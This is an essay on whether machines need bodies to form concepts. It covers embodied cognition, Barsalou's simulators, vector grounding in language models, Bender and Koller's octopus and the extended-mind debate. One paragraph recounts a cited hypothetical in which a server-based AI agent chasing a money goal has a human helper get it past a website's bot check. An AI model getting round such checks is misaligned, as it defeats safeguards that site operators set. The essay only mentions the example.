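A humanoid robot that balanced on two legs and used its hands would have most of what Lakoff and Johnson's account requires, but it would lack a human upbringing. They insist that direct physical experience always depends on more than having a certain kind of body.

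### Metaphor inside a computer

Lakoff and Johnson present their theory as a rival to the view that thinking is computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether the two conflict. Reasoning by metaphor means taking part of the content of one concept, such as that a runner gets tired, and applying it to another. Computational theories describe how a system processes states with content, so nothing prevents a program from doing this.

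The strongest support for this objection comes from Lakoff and Johnson themselves, who in 1999 rested much of their case on three computer models. Terry Regier's neural network received simple geometric scenes as they would fall on a retina, each with a correct description in some language, and learned to apply words like "on" and "above" to new scenes. Regier built it from structures known from the human visual system, such as cells that respond to a particular orientation. David Bailey's model learned verbs for hand movements and could use a simulated body to carry out commands containing them. Srini Narayanan wrote a general program for controlling movement, with stages such as getting ready, starting, continuing, stopping and checking whether the goal has been reached. He then used it to draw conclusions from economic news, such as a report that France fell into a recession and Germany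 pulled it out.

Lakoff and Johnson called the models existence proofs, which show that a mechanism for seeing or moving can also do conceptual work. They conceded that this doesn't prove human brains use it that way. Lakoff and Narayanan still defend the general idea in *The Neural Mind* (2025), which treats metaphors as neural constructs shaped by the body.

Regier's network had no eyes and never moved, but its spatial categories reflected human vision because Regier had copied parts of human vision into it. This suggests that a machine's concepts can bear the mark of a body the machine doesn't have, a point Lakoff and Johnson didn't emphasize.

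### Numbers as places on a path

Mathematics is a hard case for the theory, since numbers have no weight, shape or location. Lakoff and Núñez argue in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people nevertheless understand mathematics through metaphors from everyday physical activity. In arithmetic, they say, people think of numbers as collections of objects, things built from parts, lengths of a measuring stick, and places on a path. On the path, zero is the starting point, adding means moving farther along, and the negative numbers lie on the other side of zero.

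The path helps to make sense of a number that puzzles many students, i, the square root of −1. Multiplying a number by −1 sends it to the opposite side of zero, which amounts to a half turn about the starting point. If multiplying by i is a quarter turn, then doing it twice makes a half turn:

i · i = −1

Lakoff and Núñez propose that people understand infinity by thinking of endless processes as if they had a final result, the way walking to a door does. On this view, people think of the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on as "arriving" at 1.

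Reviewers liked the project more than its details. The reviewer for *American Scientist* (2001) thought that Lakoff and Núñez largely succeeded in describing the ideas behind mathematics, but found serious mathematical errors in their book. Lakoff and Núñez wrote against platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of human minds, but the reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America thought the book might help platonists. They have always struggled to explain how finite, physical people could come to know such objects, and the reviewer saw the beginnings of an answer in the book.

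The same reply applies to machines. An account of the route people take to the number i doesn't rule out other routes. A program can start from the rule i · i = −1 and calculate without imagining a turn, and programs without bodies now prove important theorems. Even the bodily route doesn't need a human body, because a wheeled robot also moves along paths and makes quarter turns.

### How Barsalou's theory stores a car

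Lakoff and Johnson say little about what happens in someone's head when they think about a car. Barsalou's *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999) gives a step-by-step account. *Grounded cognition*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits it with much of the later interest in such theories.

Barsalou distinguishes two ways a mind could store concepts. An amodal concept is stored in a code unrelated to any of the senses, just as the word "car" does not resemble a car. A modal concept is stored in sensory and motor form, in the same brain systems that are active when a person sees, hears or drives a car. Ordinary computers use amodal codes, such as the string 1011 that stands for a press of the period key in Barsalou's example. He thinks human concepts are modal.

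Suppose someone examines a car for the first time. Seeing it activates neurons in the visual areas of the brain. As the person attends to a wheel, then a door, then a window, the brain records the small part of the activity that corresponds to each. As the person walks around the car, looks under the hood and climbs in, the brain links these records according to where the parts are. Pressing the gas pedal adds records of the foot moving, the roar of the engine, the vibration of the seat and perhaps mild excitement.

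A second car reminds the person of the first, and the memory directs attention to the same parts of the new car. The person stores the new car's doors as an alternative to the first car's doors. Links form between memories of parts that belong to the same car, while memories of different cars' doors inhibit one another. After seeing many cars, the person has a store of linked memories that can partly re-create the experience of a car, even one the person has never seen. Barsalou calls this store a simulator and holds that it is the person's concept of a car.

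In Barsalou's theory, a simulator serves as a concept. Something counts as a car if the car simulator can produce a good enough match for it, and a person who sees only the front of a car can simulate the trunk and expect to find one. Critics had long objected that theories of this kind reduce the mind to a collection of pictures, and that a picture of snow and a picture of a ball don't combine into a snowball. Barsalou answers that attention has already separated the parts, so the mind can recombine them. People can easily imagine a chair running because it has legs, but they find it hard to imagine a running watermelon.

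Barsalou contrasts the printed word "cup" with a perceptual symbol for a cup. Tilting the word doesn't change its meaning, but tilting the perceptual symbol makes it represent a tipped cup. Because a perceptual symbol's form affects its meaning, an agent with different senses would have different concepts. Barsalou calls this variable embodiment. It applies even among people, whose eyes differ slightly, so two shoppers looking for bananas simulate slightly different yellows.

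The body also affects what a person can do with a concept. Barsalou imagines someone in a restaurant who wants to hide from a person coming in. By simulating a newspaper and a matchbook, they work out that only the newspaper will cover their face. A robot whose only "face" is a lens the size of a shirt button could recognize both objects as well as anyone and still conclude that the matchbook would cover it.

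Barsalou argues that an ordinary computer has no modal concepts because it turns input into an arbitrary code. He thinks engineers could give a machine such concepts by having it store selected parts of the states of its cameras and other devices, and later re-create those states in the same devices to recognize or imagine things. Its concepts would have "a distinctly nonhuman character", because its devices are unlike human senses. A wheeled robot's concept of a car would include the sight of a bumper at camera height and the echo from a range-finder, but not the feel of a pedal or any excitement. A humanoid robot that could drive would have a concept closer to the human one. But looking human wouldn't be enough, because a concept consists of states of the senses and muscles, and Barsalou expects a close match only from machines that are "much more biological in nature."

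Barsalou concludes that computers can't have a human conceptual system, but his theory supports this only if having the system means having an exact copy of it. He accepts that two people who see yellow slightly differently both have the concept of yellow, because they share it at a more general level. He doesn't say how much the senses must differ before the concept does too, and he didn't formulate the theory mathematically.

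### The pan and the way to hold it

One objection to both theories rests on a distinction between concepts and conceptions, which the philosopher Georges Rey drew in the 1980s and Shapiro has since used against embodied theories. The concept of a bachelor is the concept of an unmarried man. A person's conception of bachelors also includes what they think is typical of them, perhaps being young or going to a lot of parties. Someone who learns that a bachelor is 80 and hates parties doesn't conclude that he is married. Similarly, the way a hand grips a pan may belong to people's conception of pans and not to the concept. Experiments in which words or pictures of objects prompt matching hand movements wouldn't settle this, because features that belong only to the conception could produce the same effects.

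If Rey and Shapiro are right, a robot with a suction gripper can share the human concept of a pan and differ from people only in its conception of pans, which is the weak prediction. The strong prediction would hold only for concepts that people can't define without mentioning a body, and the concept of a pan doesn't seem to be one of them.

It is hard to say where a concept ends and a conception begins. Bachelor is an unusually easy case because it has a short definition, which cup lacks. A definition of cup that mentions drinking brings in an activity that needs a mouth, and one that mentions only holding liquid includes buckets. Barsalou doesn't separate concepts from conceptions. For him, people understand chairs adequately when they can simulate the range of experiences of chairs common in their culture, including what people do with them. By that standard, a robot that identifies chairs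 perfectly but can't simulate sitting has an incomplete concept, while by Rey's it may have the whole concept and a thin conception.

This dispute is partly about the meaning of a word. It is more useful to ask which differences in an agent's internal state change how it sorts things or reasons about them. A different grip usually doesn't change how an agent sorts pans, but it may change how the agent reasons, as it did for the robot with the matchbook.

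### Anger, truth and justice

Critics have focused most on abstract concepts. Someone thinking about a pan could re-create its look and weight, but it isn't obvious what they would re-create in their senses and muscles to think about justice or democracy. In 2009 the philosopher Guy Dove argued for what he called representational pluralism, the view that the mind uses perceptual symbols for some concepts and other kinds of representation for others.

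Lakoff and Johnson argue that people understand abstract concepts through metaphor. For example, people understand anger as hot liquid that builds up in a container until it explodes. Barsalou objects that someone who knew only this would hardly understand anger. Such a person also couldn't decide which facts about liquids apply to anger without already knowing something about anger. And "exploded" in "he exploded" may now simply have a second meaning, which people understand without thinking of liquids.

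Barsalou proposes that people store what they notice in their own minds, just as they store sights and sounds. An abstract concept picks out part of a sequence of events, some of them inside the person. In his example for truth, someone hears that there is a balloon above a cloud, simulates the scene, looks outside and finds that the view matches the simulation. After many such experiences, the person has a simulator for the match, which is the everyday concept of truth. When the two don't match, the person learns what it is for something to be false. Anger also starts with a mismatch, between the world and a goal, and adds a strong feeling and an urge to act.

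Barsalou offers these as proof that a perceptual theory can represent abstract concepts, and grants that people may not represent them this way. His evidence was a pilot study with Karen Solomon, in which people describing concepts mentioned events and mental states more often for truth and magic than for cars and watermelons. His account also covers only a core, everyday sense of truth. Justice is harder to explain this way. An observer might expect two children to get equal slices of cake and notice that they don't, but people who agree about the size of every slice can still disagree about whether the division was just, because simulating the scene doesn't determine which comparison to make.

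*Grounded cognition*, which is sympathetic to theories like Barsalou's, acknowledges that nobody understands abstract concepts well. It adds that theories of amodal symbols have explained them even less well, which is a fair reply to critics who treat concepts like justice as a problem only for grounded theories.

If Barsalou is right about truth, some abstract concepts may be easier for a machine to acquire than concrete ones. His account of truth requires an agent that forms an expectation, checks it against its senses and records the outcome. It doesn't mention hands, legs or an upright posture. A wheeled robot with a camera could meet those conditions, but it may lack part of the human concept of a chair, which on the same theory includes what it is like to sit down.

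## Views on which a machine needs no body to form concepts

If a wheeled robot could acquire the concept of truth in the way Barsalou describes, a program on a server might too. Several researchers have argued that a machine could form concepts without a body. Some think a digital environment can supply the feedback that a body supplies to a person. Others think training can connect a language model's internal states to things in the world, or that text already contains what people with bodies have learned.

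### Feedback from a world of files

Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an agent needs consistent feedback from something outside its symbols, which need not be physical. They define an agent as anything that senses and acts on its environment in a continuing loop, and that environment may consist of files and web pages. Grounding, as they define it, requires a consistent and causal connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, a weaker requirement than that of Pfeifer's group. They don't count the computer that runs a program as its body, since the program could run equally well on another computer.

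One paper collects five published definitions of intelligence and argues that an agent would satisfy all of them if it had motivation, could predict, understood causes and learned from experience. Motivation means ranking some states of the environment above others. A program that only rearranges symbols has no basis for such a ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside, for example from a person who sets a goal. Predicting a signal needs no grounding, according to the paper, because language models learned to write like people from the statistics of text alone. Understanding causes requires interaction, since the agent has to act and register what changes. Learning from experience requires a ranking of states and a method for reaching the better ones, and programs have learned chess and Go by this kind of trial and error.

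Their example is a language model that runs on a server, uses tools and the internet, keeps notes in files, and writes its own programs. A cooperative person gives it a goal, such as earning a certain sum by a deadline, and carries out its requests, such as getting past a website's check for bots. The agent tries selling code fixes, data processing and small pieces of software, works out which pays best, and does more of that.

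Ma and Narayanan's conclusion that intelligence doesn't need a body follows if the four properties are enough for intelligence and one agent without a body could have them all. Their conclusion that intelligence needs grounding also requires that nothing could be intelligent in some other way, which they don't show. Their case against the need for a body is therefore stronger than their case for the need for grounding.

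An agent can't learn that an action has a certain effect without treating different occasions as the same kind. Suppose an agent runs an online shop and gets refund requests for cups it ships in envelopes but not for cups it ships in padded boxes. It then tries envelopes for plates and T-shirts, and only the plates bring complaints. From then on it orders boxes for anything whose description includes "glass" or "porcelain". The agent now has an internal state that it uses to sort goods and draw conclusions about new ones. That makes the state a concept, and one quite close to "fragile".

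But the agent relies on other people's bodies. Customers unpack the parcels, see the cracks and write to complain, and the cooperative person does physical tasks for it. Ma and Narayanan stipulate that all the ideas come from the agent. That makes the agent the intelligent one, but it leaves open whether the agent and its helpers together count as having a body. Their argument is strongest for concepts of digital things, such as a file or a password. A program can learn what deleting does by deleting a file and then finding it missing, without anyone's physical help.

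Some proponents of this view hold that physical intuition about things like cups and weights isn't necessary for intelligence, and that a program could in theory learn it from images and sound. But they concede that embodied experience may be the only practical way to acquire it.

The view contradicts Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis, which requires sensors and moving parts in the physical world, and it contradicts the claim that every concept needs a body. It is compatible with the claim that agents produce their own information by acting, because the online agent does that whenever it runs a command and reads the result. It is also compatible with the conceptualization thesis, since Lakoff and Johnson would expect an agent whose whole world is files to have different concepts from ours.

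### Simulated bodies

Ma and Narayanan also describe a middle position, that a machine needs a body but a simulated one is enough. They trace it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Yonatan Bisk and colleagues. A simulated robot has a shape, joints and sensors, and it bumps into simulated walls. Madame, the one-eyed vehicle in Lungarella and Sporns's experiments, was a simulated robot.

The argument for this position is that a controller ends up in the same states if a simulator answers its every command with the signals a physical body would have returned. Its concepts could then differ from those of a physical robot only if the body is part of the concepts, and not just a cause of them. So the position conflicts with the constitution thesis but agrees with nearly everything Pfeifer's group claimed.

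Real simulators leave things out. In a simulator without heat, a robot can't learn that a cup of coffee may burn someone. A related objection, which Ma and Narayanan attribute to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that the physical world always contains more than a digital one can represent. They answer with the sampling theorem, by which a recording can capture a continuous signal exactly if it samples at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Forty thousand samples a second, for example, are about enough for the highest pitch that people hear. The theorem shows that a digital recording can be faithful, but it doesn't help an agent whose environment contains nothing to record, such as a web server with no cups.

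Some biologists and neuroscientists object that thinking grows out of an organism's effort to stay alive, and that a simulated hand keeps nothing alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a difficult long-term goal, and that a digital goal could be equally demanding. This reply is reasonable for intelligence but weaker for a concept like hunger, where something other than a difficult goal seems to be missing.

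### How a list of numbers could be about cups

A language model that only predicts text has no environment to act on. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so "cup" ends up near "mug". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply Harnad's question about symbols to these vectors, asking how the vector for "cup" could be about cups without a human reader to interpret it that way.

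Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two things that people call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a concept to sensory and motor states in the same mind, as Barsalou's theory links the concept of a car to the roar of an engine. Referential grounding links an internal state to the thing it represents. Harnad's proposal was of the sensorimotor kind, and they think it does not solve the grounding problem. If the word "horse" gets its meaning from an inner image of a horse, something still has to make that image represent horses.

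Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict the next stretch of a record of everything people sense and do over a lifetime. Its state for "football" would be richly linked to kicking, cheering and the sight of a pitch. But the model would have learned only from recordings of footballs, just as a language model learns only from sentences about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, though they regard this as a difference of degree.

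Their own argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and if some process of selection or learning kept the state because it carried that information.
2. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it.
3. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, the training favors internal states that help it get the facts right.
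4. Some internal states of such models are therefore about things in the world.

The first premise comes from a standard theory of biological functions. On this theory, the function of hearts is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, when a model makes a false statement, one of its states has failed at its function, so occasional errors don't count against the argument. Enriched uranium illustrates the second premise. Hardly anyone has been near it, but people can think about it because they heard or read about it from others, who got the information from others in turn. The third premise describes a standard stage in building chatbots. People rank several answers to the same question by standards that include accuracy, and further training makes the model produce more answers like the ones they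 ranked highly.

The third premise is the weakest, because the people who rank answers usually rely on their own beliefs instead of checking the cups. When they share a mistake about cups, training favors a state that matches the mistake. One could then say the state's function is to track what the raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably answer that the standard is accuracy, which raters apply imperfectly. The two descriptions fit the training equally well except where raters go wrong.

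More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can be enough on its own in some domains. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation is often a more compact way to predict the next word than memorizing sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers found internal states that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed one of these states so that a piece switched sides, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. However, Othello's fixed rules and small board make it simpler than what most writing describes.

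On this view a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model broke down requests like "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot to perform. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so the robot added nothing to what the model's states were about. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body may strengthen the connection between a model's states and the world if the model's training does depend on whether the robot succeeds. They disagree with Harnad, and also with Ma and Narayanan, who treat grounding as something that comes with having a body.

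### Reference without a concept

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reach a similar conclusion about words in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Someone can use the name "Peano" to refer to the mathematician even if their only belief about him is false, because they picked up the name from people who used it for him. Language models also pick up their words from people who used those words to refer to things, so the models' words may refer too.

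*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but denies that it gives these outputs meaning. One expression can stand for many things, so the speaker's intention has to determine which one is meant, and on this view language models have no intentions. A person who knows nothing true about Peano can still intend to talk about him. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the right target but thinks they have not solved the problem.

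Even if a language model's words refer, the model may lack the concepts. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explores the idea that a model's output has meaning in the way a copied page does, through a causal chain back to an original. A library is full of words that refer to cups, but it has no concept of a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the model's internal states, which helps, but something can meet their conditions without having concepts too. They point out that groups of neurons in the visual system represent edges without knowing anything about edges. The Othello states come closer to being concepts, because the model uses them to work out which moves are legal.

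This second view contradicts Harnad's claim that no amount of text could give symbols a meaning of their own. But it is compatible with Barsalou's theory, which describes the form in which people store concepts, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that sensory and motor links may help explain how those concepts work. They even come close to the conceptualization thesis when they suggest, in a blog post on the published version of their article, that a language model's concepts may be partly or wholly "alien" because its training is so unlike a human life.

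### Thinking without ever having sensed

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) disputes the claim that thinking requires senses, which is often used to argue that language models don't think because they have no senses. The claim is false if there could be even one being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. Chalmers calls such a being a pure thinker.

The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something similar, a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his sight veiled and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still be sure that he existed. The example isn't perfect, since the man could see if someone lifted the veil. Chalmers prefers the example of a computer system that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that such a system is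 conceivable, and that whatever is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out.

He then looks for something that would rule it out. He considers the theories that tie thought to the senses, the environment, tools, the body and movement. In each case, he finds that the evidence supports the claim that some thoughts depend on these things, but not that all do.

An opponent might reply that scientists could still discover a hidden feature that all thinking shares and that requires senses. Chalmers concedes this, but adds that a system that met every ordinary test for thinking without the hidden feature would be doing something just as good, even if people refused to call it thinking. Whether that satisfies the opponent depends on how much they trust intuitions about imaginary beings. Chalmers describes his case as a brisk overview, and he claims only that lacking senses doesn't prevent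 a language model from thinking, not that any language model thinks.

His account of which concepts a being without senses could have is more useful for understanding machine concepts. He also considers a pure thinker that can read and write but has no other contact with the world, which is the case closest to a language model.

| Concepts | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
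| two, therefore, cause, I | yes | yes |
| water, Barack Obama | only through a description | yes, through other speakers |
| red, loud, painful | in part, through their structure | in part, helped by other speakers |
| walking, dancing | in theory only | in part |
| space | as mathematics | as mathematics, and arguably no more |

Chalmers explains what is missing for "red" with a well-known thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can answer questions about red but lacks something she gains when she first sees it.

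Chalmers thinks a pure thinker would lack, or only partly have, some concepts, including those of space and bodily movement, which Lakoff and Johnson regard as basic. They disagree with him about whether the rest are built on these. For number, there is a real disagreement only if someone claims that no possible mind could understand it except in the way Lakoff and Núñez say people do. Chalmers notes that Barsalou held that human concepts are modal but allowed that AI systems might have amodal ones.

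### Text as a record of other people's bodies

The third view accepts much of the embodied theorists' position. It holds that people learn about the world by moving and sensing, that they put what they learn into words, and that a program can recover much of it from the words. Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues state this view most fully in *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025). In their account, each person has a private model of their surroundings, learned through their own body. As people talk, they settle on words that help them share these models, and language comes to hold a collective model of the world. A language model learns an approximation of that collective model. They describe society as the encoder and the language model as the decoder.

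A simple game that they review, due to the philosopher David Lewis, makes the encoding step precise. A sender sees an object x and sends a message m. The receiver tries to work out from m what the sender saw. The two adjust their habits to raise the score

J = E[ log₂ R(x | m) ]

where R(x | m) is the probability that the receiver gives to the right object and E is the average over many rounds. Suppose the sender sees a glass jar, a leather flask, a china plate or a napkin, equally often. With no message, the receiver gives each a probability of 1/4, and the score is −2. If the sender has one word for things that hold liquid (the jar and the flask) and another for the other two, the receiver can narrow it down to two objects, and the score rises to −1.

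A pair of robots with suction grippers might instead have one word for smooth, stiff things (the jar and the plate) and another for the rest. That language also scores −1, so neither is better by this measure. But a learner would acquire a category of containers from the first language and a category of things a suction cup can lift from the second. A program that learns from human writing is like a learner of the first language, whatever body it has.

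Taniguchi and colleagues regard this game as too limited because it has only two players with fixed roles, and they replace it with a model in which many agents settle on shared words. The game also differs from language model training in that the receiver finds out over many rounds whether its guesses were right, while a program that only reads gets the messages and never the objects.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

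The best-known objection rests on the difference between form and meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what someone intends to communicate by it. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention it can convey. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns from form alone can't learn meaning, however much it reads.

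Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually cuts in, posing as one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other person describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and later, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a stick, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail. In 2019, the language model GPT-2 answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear question.

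Bender and Koller's argument has failed as a forecast about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The octopus in the thought experiment had also read only two people's messages, whereas language models learn from a large share of what people have published, including instructions for building things. A defender of Bender and Koller can still say that giving good answers is not the same as grasping meaning, but can then no longer use the argument to predict what a machine will be unable to do.

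Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text, so their argument doesn't cover a chatbot that people have also trained for accuracy. They make the same point about Java, where the meaning of a program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a system that had seen only Java code would lack those meanings. But an agent that runs the code can see both the inputs and the outputs without having a body. Bender and Koller therefore show that a learner needs something besides form, but not that it needs a body.

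Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that form and meaning are so separate. Word order often follows the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and people may mention red with orange more often than with green. The forms thus give a learner some information about how the meanings are arranged.

The relations among words can still leave open what the words refer to. "Left" and "right" are the clearest example. Someone who knew only how the words in a text relate to one another could swap these two throughout and notice almost nothing wrong. A person or a robot could settle which is which by raising a hand, and a program could do it with a single labeled photograph. The gap is therefore small, and a few such links between words and things are enough to close it without a lifetime of human experience.

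### Why different data might give similar results

Supporters of the third view can also cite evidence that models trained on different kinds of data develop similar internal arrangements. Chalmers mentions work by the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues suggesting that a model that had learned color words from text arranged them in almost the same way as a model with images. He finds this unsurprising because an image file is a string of numbers, which a person could in principle write out as text, and a powerful enough model should learn much the same from either. On this view, what a model learns depends on the information in its data, not on the sense through which the data arrives.

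If text models and image models arrange concepts similarly, there are two possible explanations. Text and photographs may both reflect the same world, in which case a robot with a very different body should arrive at a similar arrangement from its own experience. Or both may reflect the people who made them, since people choose what to write about and what to photograph. The first explanation would count against the conceptualization thesis, and the second would support it. Comparing the models can't show which is right, because people produced both sets of data. Finding out would require data that an agent with a different body had collected through its own movements.

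### Human bodies at one remove

Many critics reply that the third view still depends on other people's bodies. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalize this argument with a diagram of the routes by which people and language models arrive at statements about the world. People can consult what others have written, but they also have an arrow leading straight to the world, which represents experience. The language model's route has no such arrow. They conclude that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people had already grounded.

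Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a program that has only read depends on people to connect its words to the world. They deny that this matters for reference, since people also depend on others for the word "uranium". The comparison holds for "uranium" but is weaker for language as a whole. A person who reads about uranium has handled other metals and knows what it means for something to be heavy or to make people ill, whereas the program depends on others for every word. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case.

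On the third view, the learner doesn't need a body, but somebody needed one to form concepts like "cup" in the first place. This is consistent with Lakoff and Johnson, who held that people take over metaphors from their culture, and with the conceptualization thesis as it applies to the people who wrote the text. It contradicts only the claim that each thinker must acquire the basic concepts through its own body.

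Inheriting concepts from text also has a limit, because people don't write down everything they can do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the unwritten part tacit knowledge, and a cyclist's sense of balance is a standard example. How hard to squeeze a full paper cup is probably another. People also don't write down what would matter to a body they don't have. A robot with a suction gripper that took its categories from text would start with a good idea of what a container is, but would have to discover for itself that it can lift the jar and not the flask.

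## Is the body a cause of concepts or a part of them?

A robot that has learned its categories from text still has to try its gripper on a jar and a flask to find out which one it can lift. Philosophers disagree about what these attempts contribute to the robot's concepts. They may only provide information, in which case the robot's concept of a jar is the resulting state of its controller. Or the movements, or the body that makes them, may be part of the concept itself.

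The answer bears on whether a recording of what a body sensed, or a simulator, could take the place of a machine's own body.

A thinker's need for something doesn't settle whether it is a cause of their thinking or a part of it. Wheeler (2010) points out in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* that a person might be unable to do a sum without pen and paper, and that this alone would not make the paper part of their mind.

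Philosophers also mean two things by "part". In the strict sense, which Newen and Gallagher describe, a feature is part of a process only if the process includes it in every possible world, so nobody can imagine the process without it. Andy Clark (2008), in *Pressing the Flesh*, also uses a weaker sense, in which a part is whatever happens to belong to the apparatus that carries out the process. A carburetor is part of an old car's engine only in the weaker sense, because newer engines do the same job with fuel injection. A body is indispensable to a concept only if it is part of the concept in the strict sense. If a hand is part of the concept of a cup only in the weaker sense, engineers could replace it.

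### Two equations for one grip

The best-known argument that the body is a part of thinking comes from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Two things are coupled when the equation for how one changes contains a term for the other. The numbers of foxes and rabbits in a wood are coupled, because foxes eat rabbits and starve without them.

A hand closing on a paper cup is another example. Let p be the pressure on the fingertips, u the strength of the motor command, and p* the pressure that holds the cup without crushing it. A simple model is

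dp/dt = a · u − b · p

du/dt = k · (p* − p)

where a, b and k are positive numbers, and dp/dt and du/dt are the rates at which the pressure and the command change. In the first equation, a stronger command raises the pressure, while the soft wall of the cup gives way and lowers it. In the second, the controller strengthens its command when the pressure is below p* and weakens it when the pressure is above. The pressure settles at p*. Nobody can work out what the controller will do from the second equation alone, because it contains p, and p depends on what the controller has done.

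The philosopher Anthony Chemero concludes from cases like this that an animal and the relevant parts of its surroundings are one system, and that people separate them only out of habit and for convenience. On this view, the whole system does the thinking.

Other philosophers use "coupling" more loosely, for any tight loop of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Clark's example of a writer who starts writing without a finished thought. The writer scribbles, reads the scribble, thinks again and scribbles more, and so reaches ideas they couldn't have reached otherwise. Clark counts the paper as part of the process that produced those ideas.

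### The mathematician's pencil

Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that something is part of thinking because it interacts with a thinker. A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing a chemical, but the nerve isn't part of the muscle, and the release isn't part of the contraction.

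In the case of the paper cup, the objection is that the equations show the grip is a joint product of hand and controller, but they contain nothing about concepts, so they can't show that fingertips are part of a concept. Adams and Aizawa argue that showing this requires a theory of what makes a process thinking at all, and they propose two marks. Thinking involves states with their own meaning, unlike a stop sign, which has its meaning by convention. It also follows the kinds of laws that psychologists find, for example in how people store and recall memories. Adams and Aizawa hold that, on the available evidence, only processes in the brain have both marks. They present this as an empirical finding, so it doesn't rule out thinking in other materials.

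The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two replies. One is that defenders of coupling never claimed that every causal connection counts. A pencil scratches audibly as it writes, but the sound doesn't affect what the writer does next, so it lies outside the loop of hand, marks, eye and brain. The other, which it credits to Shapiro, is that something can be part of a thinking system even if no thinking happens inside it, as a single neuron is part of the brain but doesn't think.

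The reply about loops isn't enough by itself. Sensors in a muscle report its length back to the nerves that drive it, so nerve and muscle also form a loop, but the nerve isn't part of the muscle. Shapiro's reply shows that the claim about parts makes sense, but not that it is true of hands and concepts.

Clark has a more modest use for coupling. *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), a blog post, quotes him as saying that coupling is often best taken to show ownership. Dense two-way traffic helps explain why the two halves of the brain count as components of one system rather than as two separate processors. The post argues in reply that owning something, such as a stomach, doesn't settle whether it is a tool or does some of the thinking.

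Perhaps the answer depends on what the system is for. Wilson and Clark, in *How to Situate Cognition*, observe that electronics engineers usually know the difference between an input to a radio and an addition to it. A radio is for receiving and playing broadcasts, so an amplifier that helps it do so is an addition, whether it sits inside or outside the case. By this standard, the fingertips are clearly part of a system for handling cups, but less clearly part of a system for reasoning about cups, because someone can work out, without touching a cracked cup, that it will leak.

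Some theorists, including Gallagher, give up the sharp distinction between causes and parts, and define a part as something that both affects the rest of the system and is affected by it. The hand is a part by this definition, but a simulated hand would be too, because it and its controller would also affect each other. The claim that the body is a part of concepts then doesn't imply that a machine needs a physical body. Newen and Gallagher don't expect the dispute to end until the two sides agree on what the central terms mean.

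### Otto, Ada, Adder and Odder

The other main argument does not rely on coupling. In 1998 Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count the entry as one of his beliefs. Their principle is that a process that would count as part of thinking if it happened in the head should count as part of thinking wherever it happens.

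By Clark and Chalmers's principle, bodily movements can also be part of thinking. In an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, which Clark describes, people copied a pattern of colored blocks on a screen by moving blocks with a mouse. They looked back at the pattern far more often than expected, often both before and after picking up a block. When a program changed a block's color while they were looking elsewhere, they usually didn't notice. The researchers concluded that at each glance people stored either the color of the next block or its position, and looked again for the other. If fetching the color from memory would have been a step in the person's thinking, then so was the eye movement that fetched it from the screen.

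The principle rests on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays in a larger system, not because of what it is made of. Functionalists therefore accept that a robot organized in the right way could have mental states.

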